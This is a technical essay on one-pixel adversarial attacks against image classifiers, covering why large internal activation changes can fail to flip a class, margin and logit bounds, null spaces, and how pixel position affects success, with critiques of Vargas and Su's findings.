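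The review also repeats the assumption that a one-pixel change is more effective at a "high saliency" pixel, which it defines as one that "strongly contributes to the model's internal feature activations". Vargas and Su's failed attacks call this into question, because the horse and airplane pixels also changed the internal activations strongly. Saliency usually means how strongly a class score responds to a small change in a pixel, which is what a saliency map shows. A pixel can have a large effect on the activations and a small one on the score, so the two definitions can pick out different pixels.

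Other follow-up work looks only at successful attacks. Wang, Sun and Wang, in *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps*, recorded the pixel changes in these attacks and the confidence they achieved in the target class. Maps like these can show what successful attacks have in common, but not whether failed attacks share it. That comparison made Vargas and Su's result surprising.

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) comes from the same research group and also uses a ResNet and CIFAR-10. Kotyan and Vargas summarise the earlier paper as showing that changes spread through the layers to "either disappear or cause significant changes in the classification". That describes the cat and the automobile. The horse fits only if a fall to 52% counts as a significant change, and the airplane doesn't fit, because its reported fall was one point.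 Vargas and Su make the same simplification in the original paper when they propose an explanation for adversarial images, mentioning only the pixel whose influence faded and the pixel that changed the class.

Kotyan and Vargas tested the explanation that an attack draws the network's attention away from the features it should use. They compared saliency maps for the true class and the wrong class, before and after attacks that change very few pixels. The map for the true class hardly changed. The map for the wrong class changed much more, and the network's response shifted towards the altered pixels. They saw a similar pattern in maps of the last convolutional layer that show which regions count towards each class. They give example pictures without counts, but these suggest that a successful pixel works mainly by adding support for a rival class. Propagation maps can't show this because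 they stop before the final layer. Kotyan and Vargas did not draw the same maps for failed attacks, so we don't know whether attacks that spread strongly and failed, like those on the horse and the airplane, added no support for a rival class or too little.

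## Why a large internal change can leave the class unchanged

The pixels in the horse and airplane photographs strongly changed the last feature maps without flipping the class. In a typical classifier, only average pooling and one or more linear layers come after those maps. *FG-UAP* (2022), a paper on single perturbations that fool a network on many images, treats this layout as standard. A ResNet has only one linear layer after the pooling, so we can write out both steps and see exactly which changes in the maps affect the margin.

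### From the last feature maps to the margin

Let $D_k(a,b)$ be the change in filter $k$ at position $(a,b)$ of the last feature maps, perturbed value minus original, with its sign. If each map has $P$ positions, average pooling turns these changes into one number per filter:

$$\Delta h_k = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{a,b} D_k(a,b)$$

The final layer then computes the logit of class $c$ as $z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} h_k + \beta_c$, where $h_k$ is the pooled feature, $w_{c,k}$ the weight that class $c$ gives it and $\beta_c$ a constant. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ a rival. The lead of $c$ over $j$ is $z_c - z_j$. The constants do not change with the image, so a perturbation changes the lead by

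$$\Delta (z_c - z_j) = \sum_k (w_{c,k} - w_{j,k})\, \Delta h_k$$

Geometrically, this sum projects the feature change onto the difference between the two classes' weights. Any part of the change that is perpendicular to that difference has no effect on the lead, however large it is. If $m_j$ is the original lead over class $j$, the class flips when

$$m_j + \sum_k (w_{c,k} - w_{j,k})\, \Delta h_k < 0$$

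for at least one rival. The margin is the smallest of the original leads, but the rival that overtakes the predicted class need not be the one that started closest.

AllConv and NiN fit the same formula. Each of their last maps corresponds to one of the ten classes, so the weights for a class are 1 for its own map and 0 for the others. VGG16 does not fit the formula directly, because fully connected layers with ReLUs separate its last maps from its final layer. In VGG16, the projection applies to the 2,048 outputs of the last hidden layer.

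A strong change can fail to reduce the lead because it lies in filters that both classes weight equally. If "horse" and "deer" both give a weight of 0.8 to a filter that responds to legs, no change in that filter affects the lead of "horse" over "deer", although it may affect the lead over "truck". A pixel can also raise all ten logits by the same amount. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that softmax removes such a shift, so training does not penalize it. In the paper's experiments, changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a classifier trained to resist attacks.

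Changes can also cancel when the network averages over positions. An edge filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so a bright new pixel raises its response at some positions and lowers it at others. If the weights add up to zero, so do the changes, at least before a ReLU. Later layers mix many such responses, so exact cancellation in the last maps is unlikely, but increases and decreases in the same map still partly cancel.

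Even a change that survives pooling and lies in the right filters may strengthen the predicted class. Or it may favour a rival class but be too small to change the prediction, as when the predicted class's lead falls from 8 to 3. In this second case the effect on the output is still large, and the horse may be an example.

A propagation map cannot separate these cases, because it drops the signs before anything can cancel and ignores the class weights.

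Many changes to a network's last-layer activations have no effect on the predicted class. The standard CIFAR-10 ResNet has 4,096 activations in that layer, from 64 filters with 64 positions each. The predicted class has only nine leads, one over each other class, and each lead is a weighted sum of those activations. At least 4,087 independent directions of change therefore leave all nine leads unchanged. This count doesn't measure how much of a one-pixel change falls in those directions. Training shapes the filters to separate the classes, so real changes probably affect the leads more than random ones would.

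At the last layer we can calculate each filter's contribution to a flip as $(w_{c,k} - w_{j,k})\,\Delta h_k$. Earlier layers need an experiment, such as the one in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024). It computes the features of the original and the attacked image at a chosen layer, copies some of the attacked feature maps into the original set, and runs the rest of the network on the mixture. The result shows whether the changes in those maps are enough to flip the class. The method also records the length of the change in the logits, but like a propagation map, that length lacks a direction. Recording the margin, which can be computed from the same logits, would fix this.

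### A worked example

Take a network with two classes whose last layer has two filters, each with a 2-by-2 map. Filter 1 has the activations (3, 3, 3, 3) and filter 2 has (4, 2, 0, 0). Both classes give filter 1 the same weight. The predicted class gives filter 2 a weight 2 higher than its rival does, and the constants favour the rival by 1, so

$$\text{margin} = 2 \times \text{mean of filter 2} - 1$$

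The mean of filter 2 is 1.5 and the margin is 2. The table compares three perturbations by their mean absolute difference over all eight activations.

| Change | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Largest difference | Mean absolute difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3, 3, 3) | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A | (7, 7, 7, 7) | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | (3, 3, 3, 3) | (1, 5, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
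| C | (3, 3, 3, 3) | (1.2, 0, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Change A more than doubles every activation of filter 1, which has no effect on the margin. Change B moves two cells of filter 2 by 3 in opposite directions, so the mean stays at 1.5. Change C lowers two cells of filter 2, which reduces the mean to 0.3 and flips the class. C is the smallest change by both measures. It is still the smallest if the differences are squared before averaging, at 1.48 compared with 8 for A and 2.25 for B.

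Raising every cell of filter 2 by 4 would be as large a change as A, but it would increase the margin to 10. Making only half of change C, by lowering the first cell from 4 to 1.2 and leaving the second alone, gives the same largest difference as the full change, 2.8. However, the margin falls only to 0.6, so the attack fails.

I chose these weights to make influence rank the changes in the wrong order, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often. If a trained network spreads the differences between its classes over most of its filters, larger changes will tend to have larger projections, and influence will predict adversarial success better than it does here.

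Influence does set a limit in the example. The most efficient way to reduce the margin is to put the whole change into filter 2 and make all of it negative. The margin then falls by four times the mean absolute difference, so no change with a mean below 0.5 can flip the class. In general, let $n$ be the number of filters, $M$ the mean absolute difference over all filters and positions, and $W$ the largest difference in weight between the predicted class and any rival. No lead can fall by more than $nWM$, so a flip requires

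$$M > \frac{\text{margin}}{nW}$$

The limit is of little use if some weights are very large. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) constructs an extreme case by adding one unit to each layer of a classifier. These units pass the value $p$ of the top-left pixel through the network unchanged, and the output layer adds $kp$ to the logit of class 0. On images where that pixel is zero, the new classifier gives exactly the same logits as the old one. If class 0 trails by 5 and $k$ is 1,000, any $p$ above 0.005 flips the class, although it changes only one unit per layer, by $p$. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but the construction proves that no fixed limit on influence guarantees an image is safe for all classifiers.

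### The logit change that a flip requires

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, prove that a perturbation can flip the class only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the logit change. This limit does not depend on the layers before the logits.

To see why, let $z$ be the logits before the perturbation, $z'$ the logits after it and $\Delta = z' - z$. Call the predicted class $c$ and the margin $\gamma$. After a flip, some other class $j$ has at least as high a logit as $c$, so $z'_j - z'_c \ge 0$. Before the perturbation $c$ led every rival by at least the margin, so $z_c - z_j \ge \gamma$. Adding the two inequalities gives

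$$\Delta_j - \Delta_c \ge \gamma$$

The left side is at most $|\Delta_j| + |\Delta_c|$. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2 + b^2)$, because the right side exceeds the left by $(a-b)^2$. Taking $a = |\Delta_j|$ and $b = |\Delta_c|$, we get

$$\gamma \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_c| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_c^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

The last step holds because the full length $\|\Delta\|$ also includes the changes in the other classes' logits.

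With a margin of 2, the logits must therefore move by at least $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Lowering the predicted class's logit by 1 and raising one rival's by 1 makes them equal, and this change has length exactly $\sqrt{2}$. No constant smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ works in every case.

The condition is necessary for a flip but not sufficient. The logits must move at least a minimum distance for the class to change, but a move that long need not raise another class's logit relative to the predicted class's. For example, with a margin of 2, raising all ten logits by 5 is a change of length 15.8, eleven times the minimum, but it leaves the margin at 2. Raising only the predicted class's logit by 10 also satisfies the condition, and it increases the margin to 12.

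Kalita and Singh also measured the ratio of margin change to logit change under mild perturbations such as blurring, rotation by two degrees and JPEG compression. The largest value was 1.414, which is $\sqrt{2}$ to three decimals. They treat this as a check on their code, since they prove that the ratio cannot be higher. But it also shows that ordinary perturbations sometimes come very close to the direction that changes the margin most for a given logit change.

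We can carry the inequality back to the last feature maps. Let $\|D\|$ be the length of the list of all changes in those maps. Averaging over $P$ positions shrinks that length by a factor of at least $\sqrt{P}$, and the final layer can then stretch it by at most its spectral norm $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, where $W$ now stands for the whole table of class weights. A flip therefore requires

$$\gamma \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sqrt{P}}\,\|D\|$$

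If the margin is large enough, weak influence can guarantee that an attack fails. Strong influence removes this guarantee, but the attack may still fail.

### The same distinction for small changes to the input

An attacker can change the features only by changing the input, so it also matters which feature changes the input can produce. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) analyse this for small changes in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. They study text classifiers, where an attacker rewords a sentence and a second model measures how much its meaning has changed. The algebra also applies to images, because it requires only smooth features and a linear final layer.

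In their model, the classifier computes a list of features $e$ and a score $w^\top e + b$, where $w$ has length 1. The sign of the score determines which of two classes it predicts. The margin $\gamma$ is the absolute value of the score, which equals the distance from the features to the decision boundary because $w$ has length 1. A small change $u$ in the input moves the features by about $Ju$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every input value. The attacker may use any $u$ with $u^\top B u \le \eta^2$, where the matrix $B$ weights each kind of change and $\eta$ limits the weighted size of $u$. For one pixel, $u$ could be the three colour changes, and if $B$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the greatest length allowed for $u$.

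Two different maxima follow from this. The farthest the features can move in any direction is $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest value of $u^\top J^\top J u \,/\, u^\top B u$. The farthest they can move towards the boundary is $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, where

$$\Sigma_w = w^\top J B^{-1} J^\top w$$

In the linear approximation, the attacker can flip the class if and only if

$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w} > \gamma$$

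Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that $\Sigma_w$ is never larger than $\lambda^*$. So if the total movement $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ cannot exceed the margin, no flip is possible. A large total movement does not show that a flip is possible, because $\Sigma_w$ may be far smaller than $\lambda^*$.

For instance, a classifier might have two features but use only one for its score. If an input change of length 1 can move the unused feature by at most 3 and the used one by at most 0.1, then $\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ is 3 and $\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$ is 0.1. With a margin of 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the unused feature by six times the margin but cannot flip the class, because the used feature moves by at most 0.1.

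For larger changes, the analysis adds an error term $r$, the most by which the true score can differ from the linear one within the budget. A flip is certainly possible if $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$ exceeds $\gamma + r$ and certainly impossible if it is below $\gamma - r$. Between those values, the linear calculation can't determine whether a flip is possible. With smooth features, $r$ grows at most with the square of the budget when the budget is small, so doubling the budget can quadruple $r$. One-pixel attacks have an unusually large budget for the values they change.

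### Why gradients are a poor guide to one-pixel changes

The linear approximation suggests a quick way to find good pixels. If the red, green and blue values of a pixel change by $\Delta r$, $\Delta g$ and $\Delta b$, the first-order estimate of the change in the margin is

$$\Delta \gamma \approx \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial r}\Delta r + \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial g}\Delta g + \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial b}\Delta b$$

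One backward pass through the network gives these derivatives for every pixel. An attacker could then rank all 1,024 pixels without trying any of them. Unlike influence, the estimate has a sign and takes the class weights into account.

The linear approximation works well for small changes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the linear prediction with the true path of the logits as a perturbation grows, and finds excellent agreement while the perturbation is small. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same approximation and explains that it would be justified if the second-order term were smaller than the linear one.

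A derivative describes the effect of changing a colour value by one step or so, which gives us little reason to expect it to predict the effect of a one-pixel attack. The successful attacks of Su and colleagues moved each colour value by about half its range on the CIFAR-10 networks, and by an average of 158 out of 255 on AlexNet.

ReLUs can make the estimate wrong. Suppose a cell's input is −10 and rises by 0.2 for each step in the red value. Its output and derivative both start at zero, so the estimated change over 130 steps is zero. But the cell switches on after 50 steps, and by step 130 its output is 16. Another cell has an input of 4 that falls by 0.2 per step. The estimated change over 130 steps is −26, but the output can't fall below zero, so the true change is −4. A network contains thousands of such cells, and their errors may offset one another or add up.

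The trouble comes more from how concentrated the change is than from its total length. Changing one pixel by 130 in each colour moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 225, while changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 4 moves it about 222. The spread-out change gives each first-layer cell a small push through all its weights, whereas the single-pixel change leaves most cells alone and gives nine per filter a very large push, the kind that switches ReLUs.

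An attack can also fail because it follows the gradient of the wrong quantity. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) reports that after very long training, the gradient of the loss often almost vanished at points far from the decision boundary, and the computer rounded many of these gradients to zero. The loss was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient shrinks as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1, even when the logits still respond to the input. An attacker who follows this gradient may find no usable direction on a confidently classified photograph. Using the margin's gradient avoids this problem but not the ReLU problem.

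We can't tell from this how often the first-order estimate ranks two pixels in the wrong order, and it may still do better than chance. But testing a candidate properly takes only one run of the network, which includes all the switching. Differential evolution runs the network for every pixel and colour it tries.

### Random directions and adversarial ones

In a linear classifier, the size of the change needed to reach the decision boundary depends on its direction. The shortest route runs along $g$, the gradient of the margin $\gamma$, and has length $\gamma / \|g\|$. A route in another direction is longer by a factor of $1/|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and $g$. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $g$, with $|\cos\theta|$ typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$.

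Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for a linear classifier, a step in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best adversarial step to change the class, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Their paper, *Robustness of classifiers*, also extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of random noise, including sparse noise.

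Fawzi and colleagues tested the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule on 1,000 images per network. With LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary averaged 1.01 times the prediction when the subspace had a quarter of all dimensions, and 1.10 times when it had a hundredth. With the larger VGG-19 on ImageNet, it averaged 1.04 times the prediction when the subspace had a hundredth of all dimensions. The rule is less precise in smaller subspaces. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the ratio between measured and predicted distance was 0.03 with a quarter of the dimensions and 0.19 with a hundredth.

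A pixel has three colour values, so it spans a three-dimensional subspace, about a thousandth of the image's 3,072 dimensions and well below the sizes in that test. A random subspace of that size would give a factor of $\sqrt{3072/3} = 32$. But pixels are not random subspaces, and the attacker can choose the best of the 1,024 pixels.

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how much that choice matters. Split the gradient into one piece $g_i$ per pixel. Changing only pixel $i$ requires a step $\|g\|/\|g_i\|$ times as long as the shortest one that reaches the class boundary. The squared lengths of the pieces add up to $\|g\|^2$, so at least one of the 1,024 pixels must have a share of 1/1,024 or more, and its factor is at most 32. If the gradient is spread evenly over the photograph, every pixel needs 32 times the shortest distance. If one pixel has a quarter of the squared length, it needs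 only twice the shortest distance, while many of the others need more than 32 times. Whether one pixel can flip the class depends on how unevenly the gradient is distributed and on whether the colour range allows a step that long.

The same reasoning applies inside the network. The final layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes in the space of pooled features is flat. With 64 pooled features, a change in a random direction would typically need to be about eight times as long as the shortest change that flips the class, and half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. Changing a pixel can therefore shift the pooled features by several times this minimum without flipping the class.

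More recent measurements suggest that the dangerous directions are a small share of all directions, but that there are still many of them. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that ResNets classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for the direction with the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. It was usually similar along random mixtures of these directions. On the normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

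This is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' result because 50 directions are less than 2% of 3,072, so a random direction lies almost entirely outside them. Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curves more in these adversarial subspaces than in random ones, so it is safer to assume a nearly flat boundary for random noise than for a chosen attack. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. Paiton and colleagues did not restrict any direction to a single pixel, so their results describe the region around a photograph in general, not the few lines through it that a one-pixel attack can follow.

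Everyday distortions illustrate this more plainly. Kalita and Singh applied several to CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to their networks' input size, then measured how much each distortion changed the enlarged image and how often it changed the predicted class. The figures are averages over four convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer.

| Distortion | Average distance moved | Predictions flipped |
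|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 10% | 19.1 | 2.8% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% |
| Weak random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% |

Compression moved the images half as far as extra brightness did but flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. The noise moved them about a seventh as far as the extra brightness did but flipped twice as many predictions as the brightness change. The type of change can therefore matter far more than its size, even when the change isn't designed as an attack. These distances were measured in the input rather than inside the network, so they don't test influence.

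### Changes that have no effect at all

In the extreme case, a change in a particular direction has no effect on the output. The null space of a linear layer is the set of all such changes. If the layer has more inputs than outputs, its null space always contains nonzero changes, because the layer maps its inputs to a space with fewer dimensions.

In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured null spaces in vision transformers. The first layer of these models turns each image patch into a list of numbers. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, which one small transformer reduces to 384 numbers, leaving a null space of 2,688 dimensions. With 16-by-16 patches, the null space of the base-size model has only 2 dimensions, and with 8-by-8 patches it has none. Adding a pattern from the null space to a photograph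 can change it visibly while every later activation, and so the prediction, stays exactly the same.

The null space doesn't make the transformer immune to one-pixel changes. A single pixel spans three of the 3,072 dimensions, and these can easily not overlap the 2,688-dimensional null space at all. A one-pixel change can disappear completely only if the first layer ignores some colour change at that pixel.

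For deeper layers, the idea holds only approximately. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) considers models that turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. Because a picture has more values than the list, the Jacobian at any given picture has a null space, and small changes within it leave the list the same, to a linear approximation. A large change may alter the list, and the directions that leave it the same may differ from one picture to the next.

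A null-space pattern in the first layer has no influence at all, unlike the pixels in the failed one-pixel attacks. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes much closer to those attacks. They added noise to the internal activations just after the patch layer and used gradient descent to find noise that was large but barely changed the logits. They trained the noise on about 9,500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and tested it on about 4,000 others. It did little harm to the predictions at any of the sizes they tried. When they shuffled the numbers within each noise vector, which changes its direction but not its length, the noise disrupted the predictions significantly.

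Since the two kinds of noise had the same length, only direction can explain the difference. Liu and colleagues had to search for the harmless direction, and shuffling the numbers in that noise made it no longer harmless. In these transformers, a large internal change in an arbitrary direction therefore tends to affect the output. A one-pixel change may behave differently, because it starts in a single patch, while the noise covers the activations of the whole picture.

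## How the pixel's position affects success

The same colour change can alter a network's classification of a photograph at one pixel but not at another. Vargas and Su measured how much position matters by moving successful attacks to other pixels. They ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet and with LeNet. For every photograph whose classification changed, they made the same colour change to the original at one random pixel. In a separate test, they made it at one of the eight pixels next to the successful one. They made one attempt per photograph in each test.

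| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs flipped by the original attack | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The change almost always fails at a random pixel. It works about a third of the time at an adjacent pixel, which is ten times as often as at a random pixel for the ResNet and nearly seven times as often for LeNet. These rates apply only to photographs whose classification the search had already flipped.

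The figure of one third probably understates how alike neighbouring pixels are. If the searches stopped at the first flip, as Su and colleagues' searches did on the original CIFAR-10 images, the margin was barely below zero, so a neighbour with 95% of the effect could fail. The chosen pixel was also the best one the search found, so most neighbours would do at least slightly worse.

The random-pixel rate may exaggerate the effect of position, because the size of the colour change can differ too. Vargas and Su write that they perturbed the new pixel "by the same amount", which suggests that they added the same colour difference. If the original attack lowered a red value from 200 to 50, the same difference would take a red value of 100 to −50. Colour values can't go below zero, so the actual change would be 100 instead of 150. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so this limit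 reduces the change less for them than for random pixels.

When the full difference does fit, a stride-1 filter responds to it identically at every position away from the edges. Before the first ReLU, the feature map changes by the same nine values in a different place. Both versions of the attack therefore have exactly the same influence at that stage, and any difference must arise later. Vargas and Su did not report the influence of the moved attacks. With those numbers, they could have compared a success with a failure on the same photograph hundreds of times, which their pooled averages do not allow.

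### Whether receptive fields are the vulnerable part

Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are some of its receptive fields, rather than single pixels or neurons. They argue that neighbouring pixels fall within the same convolution windows, so changing either one affects the same outputs. They also note that the two networks have nearly the same success rate at adjacent pixels, although the attack succeeds much more often on one network than on the other.

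The windows overlap, so with a 3-by-3 filter of stride 1, nine of them contain any given pixel. A pixel directly beside it is in six of those windows, and a diagonal neighbour is in four. With a 5-by-5 filter, the numbers are 20 and 16 out of 25, and with a receptive field 15 pixels wide, they are 210 and 196 out of 225. A change to a neighbour therefore reaches mostly the same cells, and the overlap is greater in deeper layers.

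But Vargas and Su also write that a convolution gives the same result for neighbours in one receptive field, which is not generally true because each position in the window has its own weight. For example, if a filter row has weights −1, 0 and 1, adding 100 to the left-hand value lowers the sum by 100, adding it to the middle value has no effect, and adding it to the right-hand value raises the sum by 100.

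What stays the same is the pattern of changes across the feature map, which moves by one cell when the pixel does. Imagine a network with stride 1 throughout, no ReLUs, no max pooling, and average pooling at the end. Moving the pattern would make no difference to the average, so the attack would change the logits equally at every pixel away from the edges, and a random pixel would do as well as a neighbour. In the real ResNet a random pixel does far worse. Apart from edge effects and differences in colour, this must come from the strides and the nonlinear steps, and the nonlinear steps make the effect depend on the picture around the pixel. Two adjacent pixels usually have similar surroundings, while two random ones often don't. The experiment may therefore reveal as much about photographs as about receptive fields. (LeNet usually ends in fully connected layers, which weight each position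 separately, so position could matter there even without ReLUs.)

It is also unclear which receptive fields Vargas and Su mean. A first-layer cell in a CIFAR-10 ResNet typically has a field three pixels wide. In the last layer, every cell's field can cover the whole photograph, so it would include a random pixel as well as a neighbouring one. One could find the relevant width by moving each attack one pixel, then two, then three, and checking where the success rate drops. Vargas and Su tried only the shortest possible move and a random one, which is typically a dozen pixels or more.

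### What the similar rates show

The two rates at adjacent pixels, 33.1% and 31.3%, differ by 1.8 percentage points. If both networks had the same true rate, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675 \times \left(\frac{1}{2934} + \frac{1}{1638}\right)} \approx 0.0144$$

or 1.44 points, where 0.325 is the rate for the two groups combined. The observed gap is only 1.25 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 21% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to 4.6 points. The rates at random pixels also differ by 1.8 points, but there the standard error is only 0.62 points, so chance would rarely produce such a gap (about 0.4% of the time).

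The success rates at adjacent pixels are therefore close. Vargas and Su call them "equal" in their introduction, but the data don't establish that. The similarity could have several causes. Both networks classified the same kind of photographs, and the same search attacked both. If the search stopped at the same point past the boundary each time, that alone could make the rates similar.

Vargas and Su's explanation has another problem. They call the networks "completely different" to show how striking the similarity is, but then attribute it to similar architectures having similar receptive fields. A standard LeNet has two convolutional layers with 5-by-5 filters, while a ResNet has many layers with mostly 3-by-3 filters. Averaged over the eight neighbours, adjacent pixels share 72% of their first-layer windows with 5-by-5 filters and 56% with 3-by-3 filters. If that overlap determined the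 success rate, LeNet's should be clearly higher than ResNet's.

*DeepDefense* (2025) also finds similar rates, with models trained in different ways about equally vulnerable to the one-pixel attack. It attributes this to models with similar architectures being sensitive at the same input coordinates. This could be right, but the rates would also be similar if each model had about the same number of weak pixels in different places. Trying one model's successful pixels on another would show which is the case.

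Morshed and colleagues' review attributes LeNet's higher vulnerability to its "coarse receptive fields" and recommends residual connections as a remedy. But the two networks compared differ in depth, filter size and residual connections, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible. LeNet may simply have smaller margins.

### A network in which neighbours differ

Adjacent pixels can differ in how well an attack on them works. In *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier*, Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2022) studied a modified ResNet-50 that estimates the probability that a 64-by-64 image of breast tissue contains a dividing cell (mitosis). For each of 5,343 images that contained one, they used differential evolution to find the pixel that lowered this probability most. In 5,334 cases, both of that pixel's coordinates were even.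 A quarter of all pixels have two even coordinates, so chance would have given about 1,336 cases.

Alatalo and colleagues first suspected a bug in the attack but found none in the code. They then tried every pixel of a few images with a large set of colours, and the same checkerboard pattern appeared. They suggest that the pattern comes from convolutions with a stride of 2.

A filter three cells wide that moves along a row two cells at a time covers cells 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Cells 2 and 4 each fall in two of these windows, under the filter's outer weights, while cells 1, 3 and 5 each fall in one, under its middle weight. An attack that exploits the outer weights could therefore work at every second cell and fail at the cells in between.

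All eight neighbours of a pixel with two even coordinates have at least one odd coordinate. Moving an attack from such a pixel to an adjacent one would therefore always take it off this network's favoured grid, so Vargas and Su's test might well give a much lower rate here. The pattern was weaker when the search instead tried to make normal tissue look like a mitosis, with even coordinates accounting for 61.4% of 80,725 attacks. The favoured positions therefore depend on the intended change as well as the architecture.

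### Random pixels with many tries

The random-pixel rates of 3.1% and 4.9% seem to conflict with an earlier experiment by Su and colleagues, which compared differential evolution with random search. The random search picked a random pixel and a random colour each time, and it changed the classification of up to half of the images.

| Network | Differential evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|
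| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| NiN | 71.66% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% |

The two experiments count different things. Vargas and Su gave each photograph one try, while the random search counts an image as flipped if any of many tries works. If each try has a probability $p$ of flipping the image, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at only 0.7%, a hundred tries succeed about half the time.

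The images also differed. Su and colleagues ran this comparison on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, which contains rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. They included pictures that the networks had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident about such images, so smaller changes can flip them. But Vargas and Su used only photographs that one pixel was known to flip, and a colour that had worked, and both choices should raise their success rate per try.

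How common the vulnerable pixels are depends on the number of tries, which the paper reports inconsistently. It describes the random search as 100 tries per image, then says both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Neither number matches the stated settings for differential evolution, which allow about 40,000 evaluations per search. On the Kaggle images, the untargeted result combines nine targeted searches per image.

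The next table shows the success rate per try that would produce the random search's results if every image were equally easy to flip. When some images are easier to flip than others, the average rate per try must be higher than the table shows.

| Network | If each image got 100 tries | If each image got 80,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 in 150 | 1 in 120,000 |
| NiN | 1 in 190 | 1 in 150,000 |
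| VGG16 | 1 in 590 | 1 in 470,000 |

Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common in AllConv and NiN. This follows if the search made 100 tries, but a rate near one in 100,000 would be hard to call common. A search of 100 tries also fits better with the 3% to 5% that Vargas and Su found with colours known to work, although they used other networks.

VGG16 stands out whichever number is right. Differential evolution flipped nearly as many images on it as on AllConv, while random search flipped less than a third as many. So a network can have a weak spot in most images and still resist nearly all random changes. Differential evolution can find rare weak spots because it builds new candidates from earlier ones that lowered the true class's probability. This works best when nearby pixels and similar colours have similar effects.

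### Where the successful pixels lie

Successful attacks tend to lie near the middle of the image. Vargas and Su found this in their average map of 318 successful attacks on the ResNet, and in the 2019 preprint the failed attacks tended to lie farther out. Alatalo and colleagues found the same in images of breast tissue. Among 3,871 attacks that made a mitosis look more normal, the average position was about (32, 29) in a 64-by-64 image, with standard deviations of 8.2 and 8.6 pixels, compared with 18.5 for positions spread evenly over the image. The 319 attacks in the other direction also centred on the middle, with standard deviations near 10.7.

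"Success" has a looser meaning in these figures than elsewhere. Alatalo and colleagues counted an attack on a mitosis as successful if it lowered the predicted probability below 0.9, and an attack on normal tissue if it raised the probability above 0.1, so many of these attacks may not have flipped the class.

The most obvious explanation for the central positions is that the object is usually there. Alatalo and colleagues attribute the pattern to preprocessing, which centres each image on the cell in question, so the network learns to rely on that area. CIFAR-10 photographs also tend to show their subject near the centre.

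The architecture may also contribute, but the bell shape of Luo and colleagues' effective receptive field does not by itself give any region of the image more influence. A unit in the middle of the last feature map responds most to pixels in the middle of the image, but every other part of the image also has units that respond mostly to it, and average pooling weights units at all positions equally.

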